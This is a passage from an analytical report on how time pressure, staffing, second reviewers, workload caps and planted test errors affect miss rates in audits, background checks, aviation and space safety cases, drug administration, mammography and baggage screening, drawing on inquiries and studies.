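4. The client wants a lower fee, so the manager trims the budget by 5%, to 85.5 hours.
5. The next auditor finds the task still takes 100 hours, and she now has to hide 14.5.

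With the same 5% cut every year, the budget falls to about 73 hours in the fifth year. If the auditors had recorded all 100 hours each time, the same cut would have produced a budget of 95 every year. Hiding hours without any cuts would have kept the budget at 90. The budget keeps shrinking because the records make every cut look successful, so the manager has no reason to reverse it.

The damage depends on how much of each overrun auditors hide. If auditors in this example record half of it, the budget stays close to 90. Bernardi and Arnold's respondents thought partial reporting was the most likely response, so a steady collapse is probably the exception. But even a stable budget of 90 depends on every future auditor being willing to work unpaid, and the first one who isn't must overrun openly or skip part of the work.

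Arnold and colleagues add that firms with false time records charge too little for current audits, bid too low for new ones and misjudge their staff. But individual auditors often have good reasons to hide hours, since meeting budgets helps them get promoted. In *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting*, accountants who thought a reward more likely were more likely to under-report, but the expected reward had no significant relationship with premature sign-off. Sweeney and Pierce (2006) interviewed partners and seniors for *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* and found that under-reporting covers several ways of manipulating time records.

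Firms have tried paying overtime and telling staff to record all their hours. In Bernardi and Arnold's data, respondents expected fuller reporting at firms that built overtime into the basic salary than at firms that paid for it as reported or not at all. The data cover only five firms, so this is at most weak evidence, but it suggests that paying for each recorded hour is not enough if a long time sheet still damages an auditor's reputation.

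### Supervisors, penalties and obedience

Supervisors could catch false sign-offs, but they may excuse the ones that tight time budgets produce. *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response* (Hyatt and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment in which audit supervisors considered a case where a staff member had falsely signed off a step. Supervisors were less likely to say they would report it if the staff member had been under high time budget pressure. The same was true if the staff member had been confused about what the job required, rather than acting deliberately.

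Supervisors' sympathy is understandable, and those who helped to set the budget may feel partly to blame, but it hides the effect of tight budgets from the firm. Suppose staff fake 10 steps under loose budgets and 20 under tight ones, and supervisors report 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The firm hears of six cases from each group and concludes that tight budgets make no difference. Hyatt and Taylor measured what supervisors said they would do. Real reporting could be even rarer, because a colleague's job would be at stake.

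Senior management may be even more optimistic. *Perceived Adverse Consequences of Quality Threatening Behaviour in Audit Firms* cites an earlier study in which audit partners generally understated how often their staff cut corners, particularly through premature sign-off. Partners can ask for a second review, but a second reviewer who relies on the same checklist can be misled by the same false sign-off.

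A firm's culture seems to affect how often people take short cuts. Willett and Page surveyed newly qualified UK accountants for *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996). Irregular auditing was associated with budget pressure, work that seemed unimportant, and a belief that the firm accepted short cuts.

Svanberg and Öhman (2013), in *Auditors' time pressure*, asked auditors in Sweden how often they had done things that reduce audit quality. Auditors reported fewer such acts where the ethical environment was better and where the firm used penalties to enforce its norms, but more where the firm demanded obedience to authority. Under-reporting of hours was unrelated to ethical culture but increased with budget pressure.

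If these relationships are causal, a firm with strict norms can reduce poor auditing but still have false time sheets, which lead it to set its next budgets too low. However, the study can't show that penalties work, because auditors at a firm that dismisses people for false sign-offs may commit fewer of them or may be warier of admitting them to a researcher. This objection applies less easily to the result on obedience, since it is hard to see why obedient people would confess more.

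### The USIS background checks

In the largest alleged case of premature sign-off, the US government said that managers at US Investigations Services (USIS) directed the practice. USIS was a contractor that carried out background checks for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency then responsible for most federal vetting. USIS investigators interviewed people, gathered records and wrote reports. The contract required USIS to review the quality of those reports before it sent OPM the finished case. By signing off a case, USIS told OPM that it had done this internal file review.

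Blake Percival, a former USIS manager, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded. The Justice Department joined the case, *United States ex rel. Percival v. US Investigations Services*, and filed its own complaint in January 2014. The department alleged that from March 2008 until at least September 2012, USIS released at least 665,000 cases as complete without reviewing some or all of their reports. That was about 40% of the cases USIS sent to OPM over that period, or roughly 12,000 a month. Staff allegedly called the practice "dumping" or "flushing", and used a program named Blue Zone to find cases they could release quickly.

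The alleged motive was money. According to the complaint, senior managers set revenue targets and worked out how many cases the company had to release to meet them. OPM also paid USIS nearly $12 million in performance awards for 2008 to 2010. Falsely signing off unreviewed cases brought in income immediately instead of letting a backlog delay it, and it left OPM with files that looked finished.

Computer records eventually gave OPM reason for suspicion. According to the complaint, OPM wrote a letter in April 2011 about many reports that were marked as reviewed but that no reviewer had ever opened. USIS allegedly blamed software problems.

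The government's figure of 665,000 was never tested at trial. In August 2015, the Justice Department announced a settlement in which USIS and its parent company, by then in bankruptcy, gave up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. The announcement said the government's claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined. The figure counts cases that lacked a full quality review, so it does not show how many people received a clearance they should have been refused.

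The USIS case differs from the audit surveys in who decided to skip the work. An auditor who fakes a step to meet her time budget has to hide it from her supervisor, and a more generous budget or a higher chance of being penalized might stop her. If the government's account of USIS is right, the reviewers' superiors wanted the cases released unread. More hours per file would then not have helped unless someone outside that chain of command could check whether the reviews had been done.

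## Safety approval under schedule pressure in aviation, space and defence

Patent offices, drug regulators and accounting firms make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can compare hurried ones with the rest. They can't do this for decisions to launch a space shuttle or to let a new airliner carry passengers, because there are too few similar cases. Most of the evidence about these approvals comes from inquiries into disasters, where investigators can question witnesses and read internal documents that a survey would not obtain.

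Official inquiries into the loss of a British military aircraft, the space shuttle *Columbia* and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners all found time or money pressure. They also found reviewers who answered to the people they were checking, files that left out important facts, and staff whose concerns were not passed on outside their own organisation. More time would help an overloaded reviewer, but not one whose boss wants an approval or whose file omits the crucial test.

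### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the hazard to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

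The best chance to catch the hazard was the Nimrod's safety case, the written argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built the aircraft, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained open. The project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports".

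BAE had ample time for the safety case, although according to the summary its work "was rushed and corners were cut". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case took four years and that officials then signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The summary criticises BAE's planning and management and mentions no external deadline. BAE's analysts may well have been short of time towards the end, but a later deadline would probably not have helped a project that had already used its time badly.

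QinetiQ's failure had even less to do with time. Extra time reduces a reviewer's miss rate only if the reviewer actually searches the file. The inquiry called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". It also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the air force had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s.

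Signing was also easy because the fleet would keep flying by default. The Nimrod had been in service since 1969, and the rules requiring a safety case for military aircraft dated only from 2002. The fleet flew while the safety case was unfinished and with hazards still open. A reviewer who refused to sign would have created more work for everyone without necessarily grounding any aircraft.

### Overload at the ministry

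The strongest evidence of a real shortage of time concerns the ministry's project team. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness reported low staffing, declining experience and constant attempts to get "a quart out of a pint pot". That September, the team's concerns were dismissed in meeting notes as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

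The pressure then increased, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the inquiry's report. The government cut the defence budget by 3% between 2000 and 2003 and told the ministry's logistics organisation to reduce its output costs by 20% in about five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq required more flying, and delays to the replacement aircraft kept the old Nimrods in service. The project team leader had to save money and reorganise as well as keep the aircraft safe. He told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of safety supervision above him.

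The chapter concludes that he and a senior colleague gave the safety case "materially less priority and personal attention" than they should have. It calls the organisational pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss and says they partly explain the two men's failures "whilst not excusing" them.

That conclusion is plausible, but overload at the ministry can't explain why QinetiQ's staff also signed reports they had not read. The ministry's team became busier in the same years that it lost supervision, so the inquiry could not separate the two effects. A less busy leader who believed the aircraft was safe anyway might have spent the extra hours on something else.

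The inquiry wanted safety cases to be shorter. Haddon-Cave complained in his 2017 speech that they were full of impenetrable detail, sometimes included to justify an invoice, and that they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The random-search model shows why equal attention is a problem. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours to check the assessments of 100 hazards, and takes 20 minutes on average to find a flaw in any one of them. If she spends 12 minutes on each, she misses 55% of the flaws. If ten of the hazards could destroy the aircraft and she spends an hour on each of those, she misses only 5% of the flaws in their assessments, but 72% of the flaws in the other 90.

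Concentrating on the most severe hazards works only if somebody has already ranked the hazards correctly. BAE left the Nimrod's fire hazard unclassified and the ministry then rated it tolerable, so a reviewer who concentrated on the hazards marked catastrophic would have skipped the most important one.

A more careful reading of the file would also have missed what the air and ground crews knew. Haddon-Cave said nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to draw up the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar evidence, including one witness's complaint about auditors who tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened on the ground.

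### *Columbia* and the date for Node 2

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. At launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The official account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

A few months earlier, on flight STS-112, foam from the same part of the tank had struck the shuttle. NASA kept flying without first understanding the problem, and treated foam strikes as damage to repair between flights rather than a danger to the flight itself. The board (CAIB) says that the target date for finishing Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, encouraged managers to keep flying.

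NASA planned to launch Node 2 of the space station on 19 February 2004. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA set the date with Congress in 2001 to ease concern that the station was late and over budget, and several NASA employees complained about schedule pressure to the board investigating the accident. Missing the date would have embarrassed NASA, but no physical constraint required launching then.

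Reviewers could therefore have had more time if managers had been willing to ask Congress for it. The date gave managers more to lose by stopping flights, which would lead them to require stronger evidence of danger before doing so. The findings don't suggest that anyone ran out of time to review the foam records. Drug regulators face similar pressure in December, but NASA's deadline was still more than a year away.

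Managers also believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and the flight record seemed to support them. Foam had destroyed no shuttle on the programme's 112 flights before *Columbia*'s last. But if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be a 32% chance of 112 flights without such a loss. The record ruled out a very large risk, but not a 1% risk per flight, which no airline would accept.

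During the final flight, engineers had to judge how much damage the foam had done before the shuttle's supplies ran out, a physical deadline unlike the date for Node 2. CAIB described a rescue and repair that might have brought the crew home. Engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. CAIB found that the engineers' concerns "were competing with – and were defeated by" the belief that foam was harmless and the need to keep on schedule. The engineers had noticed the danger in time to raise it, but they lacked the information to prove it and the power to insist on getting that information.

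NASA had safety staff who might have supported the engineers. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's finding that NASA again had "a silent safety program, and schedule pressure", as it had before the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Safety staff may be silent because there are too few of them to follow the work, because nobody tells them about it, or because they expect managers to overrule them. More staff would help in the first case but might change nothing in the last.

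Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, attributed the organisational cause to the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". The board recommended an independent engineering authority. It had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on renewed vigilance alone. This doubt was sensible because people readily stop looking for things they seldom find.

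### The 737 MAX and its authorized representatives

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both accidents, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The fullest American inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

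An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design, so an unfinished review keeps it out of service. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's engineers. At Boeing, these authorized representatives act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and employs their managers. An engineer who finds a problem may therefore have to delay her employer's product on the FAA's behalf.

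Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and it entered service in 2017, so the project as a whole did not lack time. Boeing set the schedule to compete with Airbus, whose A320neo threatened its sales. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors in the committee's findings. Only one, production pressure, is directly about time. The others are faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight.

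The individual findings also point mostly to other causes. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would react to a certain malfunction within four seconds. Boeing had simulator results that cast doubt on this but did not share them with its customers or the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose them, but the committee called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", according to Business Jet Traveler. More time to review the file would not have helped the FAA find these results, because they were not in it.

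Business Jet Traveler also reports that a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. The engineer evidently had enough time to see a problem, but may have feared the consequences of going to the FAA or trusted colleagues to deal with it. These explanations call for different remedies, and a longer review would not address either of them.

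In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). These experts had already reached a conclusion. Giving them twice as long would have made their opinion better researched, but it would not have stopped managers from rejecting it.

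Production pressure may still have contributed indirectly. A company racing a competitor has more reason to hide bad test results and pressure the FAA, so a looser schedule might have made Boeing more open. But a company can have the same motives without a race if honest disclosure would mean an expensive redesign. The committee concluded that the crashes did not come from any "singular failure", as reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020), so it is hard to say how much difference a later deadline would have made.

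### When time was a cause

A rough test of whether lack of time caused an approval is to imagine that the reviewers had twice as many hours and everything else stayed the same. Lack of time was a cause if they would probably have stopped the approval, and a circumstance that made little difference if they would probably have approved anyway. The table applies this test to the three cases, and its answers are judgements based on the inquiries' findings.

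| Reviewers | With twice the hours | Lack of time was | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE's analysts, Nimrod | Might have assessed more of the open hazards | A contributing cause | Poor planning and a misleading handover |
| Ministry project team, Nimrod | Might have read the reports properly | A contributing cause | Belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, weak supervision |
| QinetiQ, Nimrod | Would probably still have signed unread | A circumstance | An adviser who did not do the job |
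| NASA managers after STS-112 | Would probably still have flown while the Node 2 date stood | A circumstance, though the date itself was a cause | Belief that foam was harmless, no independent check |
| Engineers during *Columbia*'s last flight | Would still have lacked images of the wing | A circumstance | Managers who did not obtain the information |
| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA | Would still have worked for Boeing | Unclear | Conflict of interest |
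| FAA technical experts | Would still have been subject to their managers | A circumstance | Managers who overruled them |

In NASA's case, moving the date would have relieved the pressure on managers, while hiring more analysts would not.

Both the Nimrod and *Columbia* inquiries included independence among their main remedies. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority independent of the teams it would oversee. This remedy fits the findings, but independence is not enough, because QinetiQ was also supposed to be independent and signed off more casually than the overloaded team it was advising.

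### What three disasters can't show

Investigators examine a safety decision already knowing how it turned out. The Nimrod's reviewers had a long list of hazards, and it became clear which one mattered most only after the crash. The project team's leader told the inquest that, had they known then what they knew later, they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly, according to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum. This is a fair defence of a mistaken rating for one hazard, but a poor defence of signing off a safety case with 40% of its hazards open, because anyone who read the reports could presumably have seen that at the time.

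The inquiry had no doubt about which pipe ignited the Nimrod fire, and the safety case had misjudged the risk from that pipe wherever the fuel came from. Disputes about the physical cause therefore matter less than they might seem to. BAE said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, and the coroner disagreed with the inquiry about where the fuel came from.

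BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, later objected that the inquiry had interviewed only 19 of the company's officials, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by CAAT, a group that campaigns against the arms trade. Interviewing more people might have spread the blame differently. However, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems had already accepted "full responsibility" for failings in its safety work.

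A more serious limit is that rushed approvals that end well don't lead to public inquiries. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 large safety decisions, 700 of them under schedule pressure, and 1% end in disaster both with and without that pressure. Investigators will find schedule pressure in seven of the ten disasters and will probably recommend relieving it, although it did not affect the disaster rate.

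Now suppose that pressure doubles the risk. There will be 14 disasters after pressured decisions and three after unpressured ones, so 82% of inquiries will find pressure instead of 70%. Three inquiries are too few to show whether pressure doubles the risk or has no effect. The chance that all three would find pressure is 56% in the first case and 34% in the second. The real evidence is even weaker, because investigators look for pressure and can find some in almost any big project.

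Records written before a disaster are less subject to hindsight bias, since their writers didn't know what would happen. The 1998 warning about the Nimrod fleet is the best example, and the Boeing engineer's concern in 2016 is another. Both show that people could recognise the danger beforehand. But some organisations receive similar warnings and never have an accident, and those warnings stay unpublished.

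A few of the approvals that preceded the loss of *Columbia* ended well. Foam hit the shuttle on STS-112, but it returned safely. So did the next flight, STS-113, which NASA launched about seven weeks later while working toward the same date for Node 2. Anyone who judged NASA's review by the outcome of those two flights would have found nothing wrong with it.

Comparative studies, such as those of drug approvals, are better evidence than the inquiries for whether haste does harm, because they include decisions that turned out well. But they don't cover single decisions as large as certifying an airliner, so the inquiries are still useful for showing how pressure can reach a reviewer, though not how often it does.

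Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general, and found that they shared many of the faults of the Nimrod safety case. They were too long, outside consultants routinely wrote them, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. Most of the equipment they covered never had a comparable disaster. That could mean the faults seldom matter, or that most of the equipment was safe enough to survive a poor review. A study could distinguish these explanations by having new reviewers read a random sample of old safety cases, without knowing which equipment later had accidents, and count the serious hazards the original reviewers missed.

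## Second reviewers, workload limits and planted errors

Organisations often add a second reviewer when they know their reviewers miss defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of all defects. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 30% of what the first missed, so both miss 9% of all defects. If they tend to miss the same defects, and the second misses 65% of what the first missed, both miss 19.5%.

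The higher figure can arise even if both reviewers work hard, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the same 54% of defects and has a 65% chance of missing each of the rest. One reviewer then misses 30% overall, two together miss 19.5% and three miss 12.7%. If their misses were independent, three would miss only 2.7%.

Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that companies in high-hazard industries may claim two-person or independent checks in their safety cases, and that people trust these checks despite a lack of evidence for them. If each checker misses 30% of errors, a safety case that multiplies the two rates to get 9% could understate the combined miss rate by more than half.

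### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and rated only three as good. In the largest trial, from 1992, three wards of a geriatric unit gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Researchers recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. But they relied on charts and incident reports and probably missed most errors, since Koyama and colleagues cite rates of 20 to 25% of doses elsewhere.

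In a trial with insulin, the benefit of double-checking was no longer statistically significant once researchers adjusted for differences between nurses. Nurses in the double-check group also reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors in the other group. A simulation with 43 pairs of nurses measured errors better. Nurses under a double-check rule caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% under a single-check rule. But the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin under either rule.

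Double checks in hospitals are also rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a paediatric hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 of these (1%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks had no significant relationship with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) and took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

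The best evidence on independent checks comes from a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). In simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses gave drugs, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when checking in pairs. Pairs therefore missed about 66% as many errors as single nurses, close to the 65% in the opening example.

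Only experienced nurses did better in pairs, catching 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Those nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, where people put less effort into a task when they share it.

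Some researchers want to drop mandatory double checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation of removing them for high-risk drugs, which followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths. Koyama and colleagues estimate that roughly 1 to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so the lack of extra deaths is weak evidence that removing the checks is safe. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues for keeping the checks but using them judiciously. That seems the better conclusion for experienced staff, provided they check separately.

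### Two readers and one mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer. Readers can recall a woman for more tests, so false alarms show up as unnecessary tests. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first decision, found another 82 by recalling 612 more women. Screening detected no cancer in the other 530.

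*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* also counted cancers that appeared after a clear screening result. Pairs of radiologists who discussed their disagreements would have raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, from one reader's 63.9% to 68.6%. That would have reduced the number of missed cancers by only 13%. Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible on the image, and no number of readers would have found those.

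Second readers may also copy the first. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed mammograms from 1.1 million women in England. At a woman's first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made no difference. First readers pass about 95% of women, so the second reader probably learns little from seeing another pass.

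In England, where other readers settled disagreements, hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which no other readers settled disagreements. There, readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when she could. The English centres chose their own arrangements, so differences between centres may hide or exaggerate an effect. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* adds that British software lets second readers reveal the first opinion, so blinding is partly voluntary.

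### Does a known second check weaken the first?

In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair did no better than one person. The effect disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows mathematically that adding staff can make a system less reliable if they rely on each other. In the opening example, two independent reviewers would do no better than one if sharing the work raised each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to about 55%.

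But working one after the other seems less harmful than monitoring together. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find rare letters hidden in 320 images that resembled mammograms. Some worked alone, and others knew they were the first or second of two inspectors. When the inspectors could not see each other's results, neither put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for one person.

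In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds people working alone spent. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first 240 images and missing from the last 80. In those last 80 images, second inspectors found about three of the nine letters, much like people working alone.

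Cymek also describes a study closer to file review, in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had already checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reader was highly reliable. So a known second check doesn't always weaken the first, and the second reader may be the one who checks less carefully. Blinding should help with that, and individual feedback may help both reviewers.

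The table compares these results with what independent misses would produce, which is the square of the single reviewer's miss rate.

| Reviewers | One missed | Two missed | Two would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek's blinded inspectors | 60.2% | 29.1% | 36.3% |
| All nurses in the 2026 trial | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Experienced nurses | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Early-career nurses | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% |
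| Radiologists who discussed disagreements | 36.1% | 31.4% | 13.0% |

Cymek's pairs did better than predicted because each member happened to find slightly more than people working alone. Hidden letters also vary less in difficulty than real defects, so her result is probably the least representative.

Two reviewers also spend more time in total. In the random-search model, one reviewer who misses 30% of defects would miss 9% if she searched for twice as long, the same as two independent reviewers. Cymek's pairs spent 15.3 seconds on each image, nearly twice as long as one person, so the extra time may explain much of their advantage. The trial with nurses didn't test whether one nurse with five more minutes would have done as well as two. The strongest reason to add a second reviewer is that she knows or notices different things, which favors choosing someone with different training.

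### A cap of 100 slides

A workload limit stops managers from assigning so many cases that each gets only a glance. US federal rules limit how many slides a cytology screener, who looks for abnormal cells under a microscope, may examine in a day. The limit comes from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which Congress passed in 1988 after press reports that overworked screeners had missed cancers.

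*Informatics applied to cytology* gives the screening limit as 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 an hour, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The hourly limit prevents someone from rushing through 100 slides in the morning, which a daily limit alone would allow, but neither limit ensures that a screener spends the full 4.8 minutes on each slide. Screeners must also record their slides and hours.

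The rules also require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases each screener passes as negative, including some from women at higher risk. A random recheck of this size finds few mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 slides are abnormal and the screener catches 85% of them. She then passes about 975 slides, including four or five abnormal ones, and a random recheck of 97 would include at least one of those less than half the time. Choosing slides from women at higher risk improves the odds, but the recheck is mainly a slow way to detect a poor screener.

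Some laboratories measure performance faster by taking a quick look at every slide before the full examination. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports on 51,792 cases that a laboratory handled this way. Individual screeners' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range is due to chance, since one person handled only 281 cases. If about nine of those were abnormal, a screener with a true sensitivity of 85% would have a 23% chance of catching all nine.

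The same study tested whether a laboratory could judge screeners by how often they reported abnormalities. The correlation between reporting rate and sensitivity was 0.83 among 11 screeners in the first period but only 0.28 among 15 in the second, so a manager who relied on reporting rates could easily penalise the wrong people.

There is little evidence that 100 slides a day is the right limit for everyone. *Informatics applied to cytology* recommends comparing each screener's accuracy with their speed and setting an individual maximum. A Polish study, *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis*, estimated that screening caught 72% of advanced precancers and cancers, and tried several thresholds for laboratory workload. But it counted slides per laboratory per year, which doesn't show how many one person can safely read in a day.

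Computer-assisted screening has made slide counts harder to interpret. Some systems scan a slide and direct the screener to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells, so she examines less of each negative slide. Laboratories generally accept higher counts for these slides, and *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* says the larger caseloads call for new limits. A cap on the number of written files would have a similar problem, since a ten-page file and a 500-page file would both count as one.

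A cap also leaves the excess work undone. If 120 slides arrive each day for every screener and the cap is 100, the backlog grows by 20 slides per screener each day until the laboratory hires someone or sends the excess elsewhere. The cap protects patients only if nobody reports an unread slide as normal. In an organisation where cases proceed by default, a strict cap could increase the number of cases that nobody reads.

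### Fictitious weapons and disguised samples

Planted errors let an organisation measure what its reviewers miss during ordinary work. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take more training.

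Planted weapons may also help screeners find real ones. In the first experiment in that paper, 102 students searched for a rare target letter that appeared in 25 of 250 images. They found it more often when the researchers added 50 images and told them the answer after each. For about half the students, all the added images contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. For the rest, half of them did, which raised the share to about 17%. Later experiments suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

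Planting targets mainly helped people find similar ones. When people searched for two different letters, planting one did little to help them find the other. An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore improve its screeners' search for guns without helping them find explosives, even though its monthly scores would rise.

A planted error has to look real, or the measured miss rate can be too low. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined images in which visual artefacts or impossible arrangements could reveal that the threat was fake. Suppose a screener recognises a third of the planted weapons from such clues and misses 30% of the rest. Her measured miss rate is 20%, but she would miss 30% of real weapons.

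Clinical laboratories face the same problem with test samples. An outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents the body already knows, then checks the results. If a sample is labelled as a test, staff can give it to their best technician or run it twice, so the result shows how well the laboratory can do with extra effort. A blind sample arrives under an invented patient's name and goes through ordinary handling, so it can also expose mistakes outside the analysis, such as a mix-up at reception or a result sent to the wrong doctor.

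A test that staff suspect can mislead even if nobody cheats, because people search more carefully when they think someone is watching. The paper on probe trials cites an experiment in which video recording improved detection overall. Some organisations may want this extra care and announce that tests are frequent without saying which cases are tests. The extra care is then part of normal work, so the measured miss rate still applies, as long as reviewers can't identify the planted cases.

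Measuring a miss rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers miss 30% of them, 20 planted errors give a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 percentage points, and 100 give about ±9. An organisation that wants to detect a rise from 30% to 40% after cutting review time needs roughly 350 planted errors before the cut and 350 after. An airport can plant that many quickly, but a team that reads ten long files a month has too few files to do so. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before sign-off so that undetected ones don't end up in a real decision.

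### Sorting by risk and working from a list

Sorting files by risk saves time by giving most of them a lighter review. Suppose 100 files contain ten defects, and a full review takes two hours per file and misses 20% of defects. Reviewing every file fully takes 200 hours and misses two defects on average. Suppose instead that a quick sort puts 20 files, containing seven of the defects, in a high-risk group that gets full reviews. The other 80 files get 15-minute reviews that miss 80% of their defects. Review time falls to 60 hours, but the expected number of missed defects rises to 3.8, of which 2.4 are in the low-risk group.

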